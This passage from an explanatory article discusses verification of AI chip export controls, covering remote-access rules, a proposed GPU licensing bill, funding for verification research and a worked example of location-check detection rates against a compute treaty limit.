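A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. A company in China can rent accelerators in another country without importing any, and new Commerce Department rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, checked before the chip could connect. The quality of the design would then matter far more, because a faulty licence check could stop an honest customer's data center, whereas a faulty location check produces a wrong report.

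### Paying for the missing evidence

Baker and colleagues name government AI security institutes, philanthropists and DARPA as possible funders of verification research. They also call for pilot programmes, which companies might join voluntarily. DARPA has funded this kind of work before, through its HACMS project, which paid for both the verified helicopter software and the professional attackers who tested it. A similar project for chips would need to let the attackers open the hardware.

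Such tests could settle several of the factual disputes, but they could not decide how much risk a government should accept.

| Question | Who disagrees | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do location checks work across a large fleet? | Trade associations and the bill's supporters | A staged trial with attackers |
| Do exported chips contain hidden tracking? | Nvidia and Chinese regulators | Access to the designs and inspection of chips |
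| How soon could makers build guards into accelerators? | Forecasters, within a range of several years | A maker's attempt to build one |
| May a company's confirmation replace a technical check? | Legislators who want light rules and those who want strict ones | A political decision |
| Is tamper evidence enough? | Those who expect owners to fear exposure and those who do not | A judgment about each owner |

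Two governments could accept the same test result for location checks and still disagree about whether to rely on the checks. Suppose a trial showed that they detect 95% of diverted chips, and smugglers then diverted 100,000. An export agency might be satisfied, since smugglers would lose most of the chips. But 5,000 would escape detection, and by Shavit's figures about 4,000 H100s are enough to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. A government that needed the checks to enforce a treaty limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to reject them.
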